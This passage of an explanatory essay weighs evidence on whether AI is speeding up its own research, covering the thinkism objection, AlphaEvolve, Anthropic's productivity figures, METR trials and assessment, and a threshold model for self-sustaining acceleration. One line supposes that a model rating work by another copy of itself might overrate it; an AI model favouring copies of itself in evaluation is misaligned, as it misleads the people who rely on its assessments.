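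Goldie argues for better chip design on the grounds that data centers are hard to build. She expects demand for compute to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years, or about 6.3-fold a year. At the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would grow only about a hundredfold in that time. Her company would profit from closing this gap, and her forecast may be far too high. But if she is right, designers would have to find another hundredfold improvement on top of that trend.

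### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, has made a more general objection. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he uses the title word for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no amount of thought about the existing literature will reveal how a cell ages, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and the cell's metabolism limits how fast they can go. Similarly, he adds, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In another post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he suggests that clever people make this mistake because they credit intelligence for their own success.

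Kelly mocks a scenario in which a new AI works out protein folding in a few hours, orders the proteins by post and soon has working nanotechnology. Part of that scenario came true in 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most proteins from their chemical sequences, often as accurately as an experiment. To do this, it needed to learn from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had spent half a century determining. AlphaFold got far more out of those data than people had, which counts against the strongest version of Kelly's claim, but drugs still have to be tested on patients.

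Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar argument to the economy in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate advances in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Electric power took about forty years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Self-driving cars also improved slowly, partly because companies had to gather experience safely on real roads.

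Most of this evidence concerns what happens after a technology leaves the laboratory. It is a good reason to expect the loop through money to be slow, since customers have to find uses for AI before they pay for it, but it is weaker evidence about AI research, where the company that makes a discovery is also its first user and often tests it by running another computer program.

### Ways round a slow step

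Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts many of these limits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, human institutions and physical laws among the things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI. He expects these limits to matter a great deal at first, but thinks AI will find ways around most of them over time, though not physical laws. He predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

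One of his examples is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Better thinking might have removed much of that delay without making any experiment run faster. He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, so detecting a benefit takes large trials. A drug that worked very well would need less testing.

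Better simulations can also save time in factories by reducing the number of physical tests. Suppose engineers need twelve rounds of test wafers to perfect a manufacturing process, and each round takes two months. If simulations let them choose their tests more carefully and finish in four rounds, the work takes eight months instead of two years, even though the factory runs no faster.

Amodei's forecast implies progress about ten times as fast. If every discovery had to wait for the last, this would require cutting all the delays, including the physical ones, to about a tenth of their present length. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, seven of them in clinical trials. Even if AI reduced the other five years to nothing, development would be only 1.7 times as fast. But laboratories can run many projects at once. If ten times as many good drugs entered trials each year, ten times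 as many would finish seven years later, provided there were enough patients, doctors and equipment. The increase would still take years to arrive, and running projects in parallel wouldn't help much when one discovery depends on the results of another.

Kelly expects AI to speed up science too, possibly by a lot, so he and Amodei mainly disagree about how much of the delay is unavoidable, which probably varies greatly between fields. Chan and colleagues think even AI systems far better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and obtaining specialised materials take time.

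### Research on computers and research in laboratories

An AI can do research in mathematics, software and much of chip design entirely on computers. Experiments on training methods also need only chips, although a large one may occupy them for months. New manufacturing processes, materials and medicines, however, need factories or laboratories. More compute can help choose better experiments there, but it can't make a crystal grow or a patient recover faster.

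The thinkism objection is therefore weakest against the software route, where the main concern is slow experiments, which run on computers the company already has. It is much stronger against claims that a better AI would soon transform medicine or industry. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a company's data centers while the rest of the economy changed at closer to its usual pace.

The two kinds of progress can also reinforce each other. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in several sectors, including hardware and software. In their model, progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite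 growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

Factories could contribute a little in that time, but most of the acceleration would have to come from software. With the 36-month chip cycle in the earlier example, a company that began each design on the previous generation of chips would complete two generations in six years, or three if design became ten times as fast. Infinite growth also requires at least one loop to become arbitrarily fast, by Ord's argument about generation times, and a loop that includes a factory can't do that.

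## How strong the feedback has measured so far

AI systems have already improved some of the software that trains and runs them. These cases help us judge how strong the feedback has become, because they show how much improving one part of the process improves the whole.

### AI that speeds up its own training

In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which the company's Gemini models propose changes to a program. Another program tests and scores each change, and AlphaEvolve builds on the versions that score highest. It made one of the kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

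This is a feedback loop, since Gemini helped shorten the training of later Gemini models. But the two training figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only that much. The actual 1% saving, if used for more training, would add less than a tenth of a point to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

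Anthropic has measured much larger gains on a smaller problem. The company tests each new Claude model by asking it to take code that trains a small AI model and make that code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

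Claude has clearly become much better at this kind of work, but Anthropic's real training runs haven't become 52 times as fast. If one person can make a program 4 times as fast in a working day, the program was far from optimal. Engineers have already spent years optimizing a company's main training code. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

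Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed all the experiments themselves. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

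### What the companies count

Most figures on how much AI contributes to ordinary research come from AI companies. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

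Anthropic also polled 130 research employees in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. The gain is hard to measure partly because people use Claude for work they would otherwise never have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

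Lines of code don't show who decides what to do, so Anthropic also estimates the share of its research that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model might overrate work done by another copy of itself. The trend also covers only a few months.

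In September, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. An agent that needs help can still save a lot of time, but the researcher has to be available and notice when something goes wrong.

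Claude's judgement is harder to measure than its output. In a test using 129 moments from real research sessions, another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggested next step better than the human researcher's 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. The rise from 51% for the best model in November 2025 is therefore more informative than the 64%, because every model faced the same unusual set of decisions.

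*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Some outsiders also suspect the companies' motives. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train." The companies' incentives are a good reason to want independent checks, but they don't show that any particular figure is wrong.

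### Trials with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known test of whether AI speeds up programmers. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

AI has improved a great deal since then, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points to newer data from a follow-up. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results are consistent with no effect. The follow-up probably understates the benefit, because some programmers wouldn't take part if they had to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

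In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers to estimate how much AI increased the value of their work. They estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the 2025 trial had been. When METR looked at what some respondents had produced, the highest estimates seemed exaggerated.

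Anthropic's staff surveys have the same weakness. In another review that month, METR (2026) concluded that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty judging their own productivity.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do a whole research project. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are a small sample, but the outcome fits the companies' description of AI as better at carrying out research than directing it.

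METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) thinks Anthropic's code figures still imply a large gain. He argues that if the new code is as good as the old, eight times as much of it means that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Under the tools formula from the Intel example, if coding has a weight of one half in research, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. With a weight of one third, output exactly doubles. Both results depend on the extra code being equally useful, which Anthropic doubts. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Claude checked his mathematics, but no second person did.

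### From faster researchers to faster progress

Faster researchers don't speed up progress in proportion, because experiments still need chips. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed from AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes this to mean that researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast. Redwood considers that far too high and guesses that about 5 times as fast would be enough. It gives the equivalent figure as around 8 times in a model by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts.

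These estimates amount to different weights for human and AI labour in research. The table shows what each weight implies for the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March and for a twelvefold gain, assuming that σ is 1 and that the pace of progress is proportional to research effort.

| Estimate | Labour speedup needed to double the pace | Implied weight of labour | Overall pace if labour is 4 times as fast | Overall pace if labour is 12 times as fast |
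|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as Redwood interprets it | 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 0.33 | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| Redwood | 5 times | 0.43 | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |

Researchers' pay suggests a weight of about one third, which fits the middle row. So even if the fourfold figure were accurate, one would expect a noticeable acceleration in spring 2026, but not a doubling.

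### The 15% threshold

A faster pace isn't necessarily self-sustaining. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how much research effort each gain in capability would have to add, using this condition:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ten times the compute adds 15 points, so multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) adds about 6.5, which is the third factor. They assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute.

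In the growth models, *r* is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, which gives an *r* of 1. The gain in research effort per index point therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

Raising a model's score by one point takes roughly a 15% improvement in algorithms. With a return of 1, researchers must put in 15% more effort to find the next such improvement in the same time. Progress therefore speeds up only if a model that scores one point higher adds more than 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on this calculation Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching models had made its research more than 15% more productive.

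Nobody has directly measured how much each point raises researchers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, the figure Anthropic's staff had reported for Mythos Preview. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a gain of about 9% per point. For the gain to average 15% per point, researchers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

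### How far the numbers can move

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table repeats the calculation with some of those estimates, with research effort still assumed to triple each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
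| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

If Ho's best guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year is right, the threshold falls to 7%, and the estimated 9% is already above it. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year because companies now run so many agents, the threshold rises. It would be about 19% with fourfold growth in effort and threefold growth in efficiency.

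The 9% estimate is no more reliable. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. If researchers became only twice as productive, each index point corresponds to about 4%. The estimate also equates a researcher's output with the company's whole research effort. Giving labour a weight of one third in that effort would reduce the 9% to about 3%.

However, the 9% gain per point is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A steady rise from 2% at the start of the period to 16% at the end would also average 9%, but the latest models would already be above the threshold.

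In a METR note, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, describe its calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite the same calibration, so this isn't independent support for it. Tadepalli's simulations, which use different data, are also inconclusive.

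### Whether the pace had changed by September

If the feedback were already strong, AI capabilities should be improving faster than before. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well steady and accelerating trends fit four measures of AI capabilities and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. But Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, before agents did much AI research. Progress may not have sped up at all on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

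Mythos Preview then scored well above the earlier trend on Anthropic's version of the index. *Over eight months of progress in two* found that the trend had become 1.86 or 4.28 times as steep, depending on the date chosen for the change. Mythos Preview seems to be larger than the Opus models before it, so the jump may have come from a one-time increase in compute. In May, Benjamin Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

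Naam, who in 2010 had used Intel to argue against runaway growth, was more sceptical. He converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive jump. His conversion may contain mistakes, according to the analysis of Mythos Preview, because one older model's score doesn't match the public figure. In September, Naam argued that OpenAI's models had shown no clear improvement on tasks taken from the company's real research, even as their scores on other tests rose. If he is right, the improvements that raise test scores may be helping research less than they appear to.

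Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in September.

But the feedback can grow much stronger before the overall pace changes much. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 26% of the research instantly, the research as a whole goes only 1.35 times as fast as without AI. At 50% it goes twice as fast, and at 90% ten times as fast. Anthropic's measure isn't a share of working time, so these figures only illustrate the pattern. Better pretraining methods also take months to affect test scores. So a steady pace in the summer of 2026 was weak evidence about how strong the feedback would be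 a year later.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

On November 5, METR published the most detailed outside assessment so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

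METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

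Part of the difference from earlier estimates comes from models that the public can't use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Estimates based only on released models could have missed some of the acceleration.

The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reasonable alternative analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gives 1.4 times. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's older models may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies'. The index also favours tasks that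 are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. If so, software progress must have sped up by more than the index did. Suppose better software and more compute each provided half of the earlier rise in scores, and compute kept contributing at the same rate. Software would have to improve 2.8 times as fast for scores to rise 1.9 times as fast.

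METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and fully autonomous work contributed less. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

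Those answers came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. Taken literally, they could put the feedback above the 15% threshold. Doubling research effort would be enough if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points more than Mythos 5, or less than 1.5 points more if labour has a weight of only one third.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying they protected commercial secrets and avoided giving other companies a guide to going faster. These are reasonable concerns, but the public has to trust METR's judgement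 on the most important points. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, so it had a financial interest in how investors saw its progress.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the August risk report put the speedup just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, a figure the public would probably have understood differently from "not yet by a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

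A doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Anthropic's chip supply grew throughout the year, and the company could use more chips to run agents. Progress could settle at twice its old rate if the next improvements are harder to find or experiments hold researchers back. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and isn't confident in its conclusion.
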